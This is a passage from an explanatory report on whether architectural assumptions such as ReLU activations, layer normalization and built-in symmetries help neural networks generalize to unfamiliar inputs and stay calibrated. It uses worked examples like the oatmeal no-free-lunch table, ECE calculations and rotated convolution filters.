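# Whether built-in assumptions help neural networks handle unfamiliar inputs and report honest uncertainty

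## What inductive bias, distribution shift and honest uncertainty mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the known answers in a set of examples, such as labeled photographs or molecules with measured energies. The goal is to get good answers on inputs outside that set. The examples alone never determine what those answers should be, and whatever else determines them is called inductive bias.

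Designers can choose part of that bias. A chemist who knows that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy can build a network whose output cannot change under rotation. Built-in structure is an assumption that the designer fixes in a model's architecture, prior or equations. Designers hope that such a network will be right more often on inputs unlike its training data, and that its stated confidence on those inputs will match how often it is right. A method can provide either benefit without the other, so each needs its own definition and test.

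### Why every learner needs an assumption

The standard definition of inductive bias goes back to a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Gordon and desJardins, in their 1995 survey, quote him as defining bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...". Bias is thus anything apart from the training data that makes a learner favor one generalization over another that fits the data equally well.

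Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, have a case small enough to check by hand. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. That makes eight possible bowls, and since each may be tasty or not, 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. She has tried six of the eight and disliked them all. The two she has not tried are the ones that are both hot and bright. Four of the 256 rules agree with everything she knows, and they differ only on those two bowls. Suppose her learning algorithm guesses that the odourless one is bad and the smelly one good:

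| Rules that fit all six known bowls | Hot, bright, odourless | Hot, bright, smelly | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | bad | bad | 1 of 2 |
| Rule B | bad | good | 0 of 2 |
| Rule C | good | bad | 2 of 2 |
| Rule D | good | good | 1 of 2 |

Averaged over the four rules, the guess is wrong half the time. Any other guess gives the same four numbers in a different order. Most people would bet on rule A because six bad bowls out of six look like a pattern, but rule C is just as consistent with those bowls. People who choose A are assuming that simple patterns continue.

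Seven yes-or-no features give 128 possible inputs, and a learner that has seen half of them still faces 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, functions that fit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, simulated a learner with no inductive bias, which picks one of those functions at random. It did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Ordinary neural networks trained on the same amount of data did much better, provided the function they had to learn was simple.

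### What the no-free-lunch theorem does and does not imply

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Schaffer each proved the general version of the result in the oatmeal table. Every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half on yes-or-no questions outside its training set, when averaged with equal weight over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

The No Free Lunch theorems would imply that no algorithm is better than any other only if the equal weights described the world. In such a world, the label of every unseen input would be as random as a coin toss, however many examples anyone had collected. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they find no good reason to accept that assumption. Wolpert does not defend the equal weights as a description of the world either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*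 (2020), he treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool and argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it is actually used on.

A weaker statement, which requires no averaging, is that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This weaker statement is the one that matters here, and it applies to large modern networks as much as to small ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines the old idea of a universal method of prediction, also concludes that every learning method has restrictive assumptions, including deep networks.

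The no free lunch theorem also doesn't imply that each problem needs its own specialised learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems have a lot in common. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Real labellings compress well by this measure, unlike nearly all random ones. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data, including airline delays and advertising clicks, into the shape of images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks fitted the true labels with solutions compact enough to prove useful limits on their error. A network's bias towards simple solutions apparently carries over to data far from its intended use.

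Wolpert replies that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution over problems, so it is unsurprising that some algorithms suit it. He is right about the logic, but Goldblum and colleagues are making an empirical claim about which problems occur in practice, and the theorem does not address that claim.

They also warn against using the theorem to explain why networks fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. The theorem concerns whole problems on which a learner generalises badly. Its connection to OOD inputs is more practical. An engineer can test an assumption on familiar inputs by holding back some examples and checking the predictions against them. (Wolpert points out that even this check involves a bias, because picking the algorithm with the *worst* held-out score works equally well when averaged over all possible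 problems.) There are no examples to hold back for kinds of input that nobody has collected yet, so the assumption has to be right without that check.

### Where assumptions get in

The most visible way to build an assumption into a network is through its architecture, the fixed pattern of connections through which it computes. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides the same small filter across every part of a picture. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to make one from a general-purpose network by deleting most of the connections and forcing many of the remaining ones to share their weights. This is a hard constraint, because no setting of the weights lets the network compute a function that breaks the pattern.

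Assumptions can also enter through the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Weight decay, a very common technique, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes it as, in effect, a Gaussian prior, which is a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. If each weight $w$ has such a prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the negative logarithm of its probability is $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. When the rest of the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, minimizing the loss with an added penalty $\lambda w^2$ for each weight, where $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, therefore gives the most probable weights under that prior, given the data.

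Wilson calls such preferences soft biases and thinks they are usually the better choice. His running example is a polynomial with many terms and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The first part measures misfit to the data. The second penalizes each higher power of $x$ more than the one before. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest total is a straight line, and if they curve, the model uses as much curvature as it needs. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial penalized this way with unpenalized 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials on three problems of varying complexity. The penalized polynomial matched or beat both at every training set size.

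That is good evidence for soft biases where there are data to correct them. The trade-off looks different far from the data, where a hard constraint still holds by construction, whether or not it is true. With only a soft preference, the network may have learned the pattern just near its training data.

Training data can also carry a designer's assumptions. An engineer who adds rotated copies of every photograph, with the labels unchanged, trains the network to treat rotation as irrelevant. TabPFN, a network for tables of data, relies on this approach more heavily. According to Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, its bias comes mainly from training on a large collection of artificial tasks and depends little on any architecture made for tables. This report treats assumptions supplied through data as an alternative to built-in structure rather than a form of it.

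### From weights to functions

A prior over weights means little by itself, since nobody has opinions about the 40,000th weight of a network. It becomes meaningful in combination with an architecture. Draw a random set of weights, and the architecture turns them into some particular function from inputs to outputs. Draw again, and a different function comes out. Architecture and weight prior together thus define a probability distribution over functions, the function-space prior. Mingard and colleagues write it as

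$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{N}(\Theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\Theta)\, d\Theta,$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the weights, $P_{\text{par}}$ for their distribution, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the network $\mathcal{N}$ with those weights computes $f$. The probability of a function is the share of random weight settings that produce it.

They estimated this share for yes-or-no functions of seven inputs by drawing 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network, without training it. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, and the probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. They then widened only the spread of the random weights from which training starts. This weakened the preference for simplicity, and the trained network made clearly more errors on simple targets, even though it fitted its 64 training examples perfectly.

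The worse network still had a strikingly strong preference for simplicity. By the paper's estimate, it made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. That was not enough, because the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity, and the preference has to outweigh that growth. The experiment is unusually clean evidence that the prior matters, but it used a toy problem and drew its test inputs from the same pool as its training inputs.

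*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) separates two properties of such a prior. The prior's support is the range of datasets to which it gives any probability, and its inductive bias, in the paper's narrower use of the term, is how it spreads probability within that range. A straight line with random slope and intercept has very small support, since it can never produce a parabola. A large general-purpose network has wide support but, for images, spreads its probability too evenly. The paper presents the convolutional network as having both wide support and a suitable inductive bias for photographs.

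### Attempts to measure the amount of bias

If bias is what narrows the candidates down, it should be possible to measure it in bits, and Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, propose a way. Fix a broad space of hypotheses and a probability distribution over it. The amount of inductive bias that a task requires, for a target error $\varepsilon$, is

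$$I(\varepsilon) = -\log_2 \Pr(\text{a random hypothesis has test error} \le \varepsilon).$$

In the oatmeal case, one of the four surviving rules is right about both remaining bowls, so getting both right takes $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits. If one mistake is allowed, three of the four rules are good enough, and the requirement falls to $-\log_2(3/4) \approx 0.4$ bits.

Almost no random hypothesis does well on real tasks, so counting the successes is infeasible. Boopathy and colleagues instead sample hypotheses that fit the training data, fit a smooth curve to their test errors, and use the curve's tail to estimate the tiny probability of doing well. They estimate that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, requires 2,568 bits of inductive bias when the hypotheses are very general smooth functions and 37.6 bits when they are neural networks. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs,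 requires 2,670 and 327.3 bits respectively. They conclude that the choice to use a neural network at all supplies much of the bias that such tasks need.

The direction of that finding is believable, but "exact" overstates the method's precision, because the answers depend on the far tail of a fitted curve and on the choice of starting space. Some results for individual architectures are also odd. AlexNet, a convolutional network, scores zero bits on CIFAR-10, supposedly because random members of the reference space already do better. Yet those members are general-purpose networks with no convolution, which normally do much worse than convolutional ones on photographs. The formula can be applied to any test distribution, but the published image figures use the standard test sets, so they measure the bias needed for familiar data.

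### Kinds of unfamiliar input

"Out-of-distribution" covers several situations that call for different remedies. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking input to answer stays the same. For example, a plant-recognition app trained on summer photographs gets different-looking pictures in a wet November, but the correct label for ivy is the same. Extrapolation, the severe end of covariate shift, is prediction outside the region that the training data cover, as when a courier firm fits a model of delivery times to trips under ten kilometres and then uses it to predict the time for a trip of three hundred. More data of the old kind can still help as long as old and new inputs overlap, but outside the region those data cover, only the model's assumptions determine the answer.

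An input can also be a new combination of familiar parts. A kitchen robot that has handled red cups and blue plates may have to pick up a blue cup. The two untried bowls of oatmeal were also new combinations, since hot bowls and bright bowls had both appeared before, but no bowl had been both. Here it helps to assume that the parts contribute separately. When an input belongs to a new class, the right answer is not among those the machine can give, as when a machine that sorts apples from pears receives a mango. No assumption about apples and pears will lead it to answer "mango", so the best it can do is signal that something is wrong.

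(The rule itself may change too. A model of house prices from ten years ago will be off today even for the very same house, and the remedy for that is usually newer data.)

### Accuracy, calibration and detection

Researchers use "robustness to unfamiliar inputs" for three different goals, and papers sometimes present success at one as success at another. Accuracy under shift is the share of right answers on the new inputs. Calibration under shift is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right on those inputs. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution.

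The plant app shows that accuracy, calibration and the ability to detect unusual inputs are separate properties. If the app identifies 60% of November photographs correctly and reports 60% confidence, it is well calibrated but not very accurate. If it identifies 95% correctly and reports 99.9% confidence, it is accurate but overconfident. If it flags every November photograph as unusual, it is an excellent detector, but it may annoy users because it would have identified many of those photographs correctly. From here on, "honest uncertainty" means calibration under a specified kind of shift.

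Uncertainty also has different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. For example, watching a fair coin for longer doesn't help anyone predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If nobody has thrown a bent coin yet, its chance of landing heads is unknown, but a few hundred throws would reveal it. The distinction matters for inputs far from the training data, where epistemic uncertainty should grow even if the noise stays the same.

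Bayesian methods represent epistemic uncertainty by keeping many settings of the weights in play. Given data $\mathcal{D}$, the prediction for an input $x$ is an average over all of them, each with a weight equal to its probability after seeing the data:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

The spread within each $p(y \mid x, w)$ is aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between different weights $w$ is epistemic uncertainty. Wilson and Izmailov note that ordinary training replaces the average of the predictions from different weights with the prediction from a single setting, so the result leaves out their disagreement.

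However, the average includes only functions the model can represent. If the true function is a curve and the model allows only straight lines, more data will concentrate the average on one wrong line. The model's epistemic uncertainty then shrinks towards zero, while its error far from the data may be very large. This mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process behind the data is called misspecification. Building in an assumption can therefore raise a model's confidence even when the assumption is false and the extra confidence is unjustified.

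### Scoring and correcting confidence

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $N$ predictions into groups by stated confidence, and let group $b$ contain $n_b$ of them. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the group and conf the average confidence. Take 200 predictions. A model makes 100 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 70 right, a gap of 0.2. It makes the other 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right, so there is no gap. Each group is half of the total, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

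ECE can be low even when confidence scores don't show which answers are more likely to be right. The same model is right 130 times out of 200, so if it reported 0.65 for every prediction, its ECE would be zero. ECE therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy, and a low ECE on familiar test data does not guarantee a low one after a shift.

Several widely used corrections to a model's confidence leave its assumptions unchanged. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The engineer chooses the number that best fits held-out examples. Dividing the scores changes the classifier's confidence but not the ranking of its answers, so its accuracy stays the same.

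A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. Users interpret disagreement among the copies as uncertainty.

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and uses held-out examples to determine how large the set must be to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee holds on average for new inputs if they come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, a condition that distribution shift violates.

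The ensemble is the least obvious member of this group, because Wilson and Izmailov make a good case that it approximates the Bayesian average above, and in their experiments it did so better than standard Bayesian techniques. It is still an add-on rather than a structural assumption, because all the copies have the same architecture and loss, and adding another copy builds in no new fact about the world. If the shared design pushes all the copies towards the same mistake, they will agree on it. Experiments have to show how well these corrections work in practice, and the corrections are the baseline that built-in structure has to beat.

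### The dispute over building things in

Opinions differ on whether building in structure is worth the effort. The machine-learning researchers Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio hold that OOD generalisation needs more built-in biases than current networks have. Sutton (2019) argues the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson*, citing the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, while general methods win as computing power grows. He lists symmetries among the things designers should leave out. Yet he grants that the winning vision networks kept convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which doesn't fit neatly with his conclusion, and his examples cover performance but not calibration. Rezaee reports that groups working on proteins, tables and molecules have recently been adding structural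 components back to language-based models after text alone fell short. Only one author screened the papers for that review, and it leaves open what still more data and computing power might do.

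## What an ordinary network does far from its training data

Among ordinary networks, which have no special built-in structure, researchers understand extrapolation best in those that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU is a common activation function, the nonlinear step between a network's layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$.

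### Straight pieces, some of them endless

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds some offsets, and then ReLU sets the negative results to zero. For any given input, some units are therefore on and the others are off. While the input moves without switching any unit, the network only multiplies and adds, so all its layers together amount to one affine map,

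$$f(x) = Vx + a.$$

With a single input number, this is a straight line. When a unit switches on or off, $V$ and $a$ change. For example, the function ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 between zero and one, and slope 3 above one.

The on-off patterns divide the input space into regions, each with one affine map. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that this also holds for networks with convolutional, residual and pooling layers. A network with $n$ units has at most $2^n$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Since the input space is unbounded, some of the regions must be unbounded too. Hein and colleagues prove that any straight path outward from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it.

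Near the data, the pieces are short and follow the target closely. In the preprint *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with a network of twelve hidden units, which can bend in at most twelve places. Increasing the training set from 5 examples to 150 raised the number of bends the network used from ten to twelve and reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places rather than adding new ones.

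More data and more units shrink this error but never remove it. Over an interval of width $h$, a straight line joining the endpoints of a curve $f$ differs from the curve by at most $h^2 \max|f''|/8$. For $x^2$, the maximum error is 0.25 on an interval of width 1 and 0.0625 on one of width 0.5. The best straight line halves these errors. The networks that Rocha and colleagues trained had maximum errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times that minimum. On familiar inputs, these errors are often too small to matter.

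### Predictions continue in straight lines

Beyond the last training example, no data constrain how the network's curve bends. A good fit to $x^2$ has a slope of about 6 at $x = 3$, and if the network keeps that slope, it predicts $6x - 9$ from there on. The error is $x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2$, which is 9 at $x = 6$ and 81 at $x = 12$.

The finite number of regions guarantees only that a network becomes straight eventually, and the last bend could be a long way out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a stronger result about how quickly it happens. Take a direction $v$ from the origin and a starting point $tv$ on it. There is a constant slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any further step $h > 0$,

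$$\left|\frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \varepsilon \quad \text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\varepsilon.$$

At ten times the distance, the slope is thus guaranteed to be ten times closer to its final value. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts with suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps.

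Real networks behaved much the same in the paper's experiments, across different depths, widths and training settings. Just outside the training range, straight lines fitted to their predictions along each direction had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks extrapolated badly when the true function was quadratic, a cosine or a square root.

The networks did well on linear functions, provided the training data covered every direction from the origin. Under the theorem's conditions, $2d$ well-chosen examples, one on each side of zero along each of $d$ perpendicular directions, are enough for a network to learn a linear function of $d$ features everywhere. A ReLU network needs data on both sides because its slope can change at zero. Linear regression without an intercept would need only $d$ examples, since its slope is the same on both sides. When Xu and colleagues kept some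 features positive in training, or held one constant, the errors grew considerably.

The straight-line assumption is sometimes right. Rocha and colleagues add the example of $|x|$, which a ReLU network can continue indefinitely if the training range includes the corner at zero. For other targets, the designer can supply the missing nonlinear step. Xu and colleagues explain the success of some graph networks on algorithmic tasks this way.

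### Confidence tends to 1

A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Follow a ray from the origin, multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Once the ray is in its final region, the gap between the scores of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

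where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate, and its probability tends to 1. Two classes can tie for the lead, but if no two rows of $V$ are identical, this happens only in exceptional directions. Hein and colleagues prove the result for almost every direction under that condition, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

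Suppose there are two classes and the gap grows as 0.5 times the distance. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{gap}})$. Temperature scaling is the obvious correction, and the last column shows the effect of dividing the scores by a temperature of 2:

| Distance | Score gap | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
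| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

A temperature of 2 doubles the distance at which the classifier reaches a given confidence, and a temperature of 100 multiplies it by 100, but confidence still approaches 1. Temperature scaling can work well at moderate distances, but no fixed temperature can make confidence fall as inputs move further away.

The theorem does not show whether the classifier's answers are right. Confidence near 1 would be justified if the classifier were almost always right far from its training data, but its confidence rises along the ray however accurate it is. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, and only experiments can show how confident a network is on unfamiliar ones.

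Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all these points, the bumps fade to zero, so the scores become equal and the same softmax gives each of $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. Softmax alone therefore does not explain why ReLU networks are highly confident far from their training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) instead makes confidence fall by combining the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

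### Why the members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong

Suppose the five members of a deep ensemble, all ReLU networks, have learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Beyond $x = 3$ they all continue in straight lines because they have the same architecture, and their slopes are similar, from 5.8 to 6.2, because they learned from the same data. At $x = 12$ their predictions lie between 61.2 and 64.8, but the true value is 144. The spread grows as $0.4(x-3)$ and the error of the middle prediction as $(x-3)^2$, so the disagreement gets smaller relative to the error as the input moves further from the data.

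Rocha and colleagues compared ensembles' disagreement with their error, first on a function of two inputs that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, the disagreement among the networks in an ordinary ReLU ensemble was only 9% of the ensemble's error. On a wavy function whose values stay between −1 and 1, an ensemble of six networks had an error above 4, and its disagreement was about a quarter of its error. These small artificial problems were chosen to expose the failure, so they do not show how often it happens in practice.

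In classification, each ensemble member's confidence tends to 1 for some class, so the average tends to the share of members that favour each class. If four out of five choose class A, the ensemble's confidence in A approaches 0.8, and if all five do, it approaches 1. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove more generally in *Know Your Limits* that, as one input feature grows without limit, several widely used uncertainty scores settle at fixed values, both for single ReLU classifiers and for ensembles. Their proof assumes that every class score keeps changing with the feature in the outer region. The fixed value may indicate high uncertainty if the members disagree, but it no longer reflects distance from the training data.

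Using a probability distribution over the weights can lower the confidence a network approaches far from its training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, for two classes, a Gaussian distribution keeps this confidence below a known value less than 1. The slope of the score is then uncertain, so the spread of possible scores grows along with the score. Such networks can still be overconfident, however, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out.

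Some regression networks have a second output that predicts the variance of the answer, but this does not help far from the training data either. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, observe that the predicted variance is just as arbitrary there as the answer. To fix this, they generate artificial inputs around the edge of the data and train the variance there to match a chosen prior.

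### Other activations and normalization

The proofs by Hein and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues cover ReLU and closely related functions, but many recent networks use smoother ones. One of these is GELU, which multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A single GELU unit grows almost linearly for large positive $x$ and approaches zero for large negative $x$, which suggests that a GELU network's output might grow without limit in only one direction.

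Rocha and colleagues found that the output of a GELU network usually grows without limit on both sides of its training data. Their network had 64 hidden units and learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Of its units, 34 had positive input weights and grew to the right, while the other 30 had negative ones and grew to the left. At $x = 200$ the network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Across five widths and three random starts, 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides, and the exception had only positive input weights. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than a ReLU network did. A network of sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. All these networks had one input and one hidden layer, so the measurements are only a first test of GELU in large models.

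Xu and colleagues also tried other activations and found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target function. A two-layer network whose units square their input continued a parabola correctly. A four-layer version failed because the extra layers produce higher powers of $x$.

Layer normalization, a standard part of today's language models, has a larger effect. It rescales the values inside a layer to a common mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the prediction, averaged over random starting weights, bounded however far the input is from the training data. In their tests with ordinary finite networks, the outputs soon levelled off outside the data. This prevents runaway predictions, but nothing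 ensures that the level is correct. If the target is a straight line, the normalized network will be wrong far from the data, where a plain ReLU network would have been right. A classifier with bounded scores can also still be overconfident, since with two classes, a score gap that levels off at 5 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.993.

Rocha and colleagues accept that their account of runaway errors applies only to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization. They cite work by Katie Kang and colleagues, who found on eight datasets that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards one constant answer as the inputs become less familiar. A steady, plausible wrong answer may be harder to notice than an absurdly large one.

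### A choice that hardly matters until the text changes

Architecture can also affect how a network handles much milder shifts, such as a change in the kind of text a language model reads. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) varied one small part of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, the function its attention heads use to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. The usual function, softmax, makes a head's weights add up to 1, so giving one word more weight leaves less for the others, while a sigmoid sets each word's weight independently.

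The researchers trained models with five different mixtures of the two kinds of head on the same web text, five times each. They scored them by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model equally unsure, so lower is better:

| Test text | All softmax | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out web text (familiar) | 21.26 | 21.79 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.81 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 |
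| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 47.24 |
| arXiv papers | 104.98 | 76.86 |

On familiar text, the softmax and sigmoid models differ by 2.5%. On arXiv papers, the sigmoid model's perplexity is 27% lower, while on tweets the softmax model is clearly better. An engineer who chose by the held-out score would have picked softmax, even though the all-sigmoid model scored best of the five mixtures on 8 of the 15 unfamiliar kinds of text. Kang and colleagues suggest that softmax suits short texts in which a few words matter, while sigmoid suits long technical ones. This is plausible, but two of the 15 kinds of text don't fit the explanation.

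The experiment covers one model size, one training collection and one pair of attention functions, so the gap might shrink or disappear in larger models trained on more varied text. Perplexity also reflects both accuracy and calibration, so the results can't show which one the choice of function affected.

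## Symmetry built into the architecture

When designers build a symmetry into a network, they decide in advance how it should treat certain unfamiliar inputs, usually for a good reason. An aerial photograph of a car, for example, still shows a car after a quarter turn. A ReLU network, by contrast, extrapolates in straight lines because of its activation function, whether or not the target is straight.

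### How weight sharing produces a symmetry

A group is a set of transformations that includes every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. The four quarter turns of a picture form a group, if one counts the turn by zero degrees. Write $gx$ for the input $x$ after the transformation $g$. A function $f$ is equivariant to a group $G$ if

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x) \qquad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every input } x.$$

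The $g$ on the right acts on the output. If a network draws outlines around the cars in a photograph, rotating the photograph rotates the outlines too. If the output is a label such as "car", rotating the photograph should not change it, so the right-hand side is $f(x)$ and the function is invariant.

A convolutional network is already equivariant to shifts, because it applies the same filter at every position. In 2016, Taco Cohen and Max Welling extended this sharing from positions to orientations. A small example shows how it works. Take a filter of two by two weights, with 3 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. It multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same place and adds up the results. The network also applies three copies of the filter, turned clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The picture is black except for one pixel of brightness 1:

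| Picture | Filter as it is | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° | Largest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel at top left | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The same picture turned 90° (pixel at top right) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Turning a filter and a picture together leaves the sum of their products unchanged. Turning the picture alone therefore shifts the four responses by one place, so this layer is equivariant. Taking the largest response discards their order, which makes the result invariant.

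This equivariance does not depend on the values of the weights. It holds for random weights before training, and it still holds after training on upright pictures alone, because any change to the original filter also changes the three copies. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant. For two such layers $f_1$ and $f_2$, we have $f_2(f_1(gx)) = f_2(g f_1(x)) = g f_2(f_1(x))$.

Quarter turns are convenient because they map a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself. A 30-degree turn does not, so a network for photographs can only approximate that symmetry. Most such networks also shrink the image between layers, which can slightly break rotational symmetry.

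### Which unfamiliar inputs a symmetry covers

Suppose that the true rule $f$ and the network $h$ are both equivariant. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$h(gx) - f(gx) = g\,\bigl(h(x) - f(x)\bigr).$$

Rotating an error doesn't change its size, so the network's error is exactly as large on the rotated input as on the original. If the network is off by 0.05 on an upright molecule, it is off by 0.05 on the same molecule in every orientation the group includes, even if it trained only on upright molecules.

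An invariant classifier gives a rotated photograph the same label and confidence as the original, so its accuracy and ECE are the same on a test set of rotated copies as on the originals. A temperature chosen after training to correct confidence on upright photographs works equally well on the rotated ones, because the scores are identical. Built-in symmetry therefore guarantees that this covariate shift won't worsen calibration, but it doesn't make the classifier well calibrated to begin with.

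The guarantee also covers only the transformations in the chosen symmetry group. A network for drone photographs with built-in rotation symmetry can cope with a new flight direction. But fog, snow or a higher altitude changes the picture in ways that rotation can't, so for these changes the network must rely on what it learned from data.

The orbit of an input $x$ is the set of inputs the group can map it to. For rotations of a flat plane, each orbit is a circle around the centre. An invariant network gives the same output for every input in an orbit, so it effectively works on a smaller input space in which each circle is a single point, identified by its radius. Rocha and colleagues argue that the symmetry holds exactly along each circle, however far the circle is from the data, but that predicting on an unfamiliar circle is ordinary extrapolation.

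### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Everything so far assumed that the true rule has the same symmetry as the network. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, study what happens when this is only partly so. They refine a classification from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022). For an input $x$ that occurs in the data and a transformation $g$, there are three possibilities:

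| Type | Does $gx$ also occur in the data? | Is $f(gx) = g f(x)$? | Example: turning a digit upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | 0 remains a 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | 6 becomes a 9 |
| Extrinsic | No | The data cannot tell | 4 becomes a shape that is not a digit |

An input "occurs" if its probability density is above zero under the data distribution. A single network can have all three types, as in the digits example.

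Wang and colleagues assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, extrinsic symmetry matters most. If every training photograph is upright, rotation symmetry is extrinsic for all of them. Once the network receives rotated photographs, the symmetry becomes either correct or incorrect. The training data don't show which it will be, so the designer has to know.

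### The errors that a wrong symmetry forces

An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label. The best it can do is choose the label that covers the most probability, and it is then wrong on the rest of the orbit. Wang and colleagues call this unavoidable error the total dissent of the orbit,

$$k(Gx) = \min_{y} \int_{Gx} p(z)\,\mathbb{1}[f(z) \neq y]\,dz,$$

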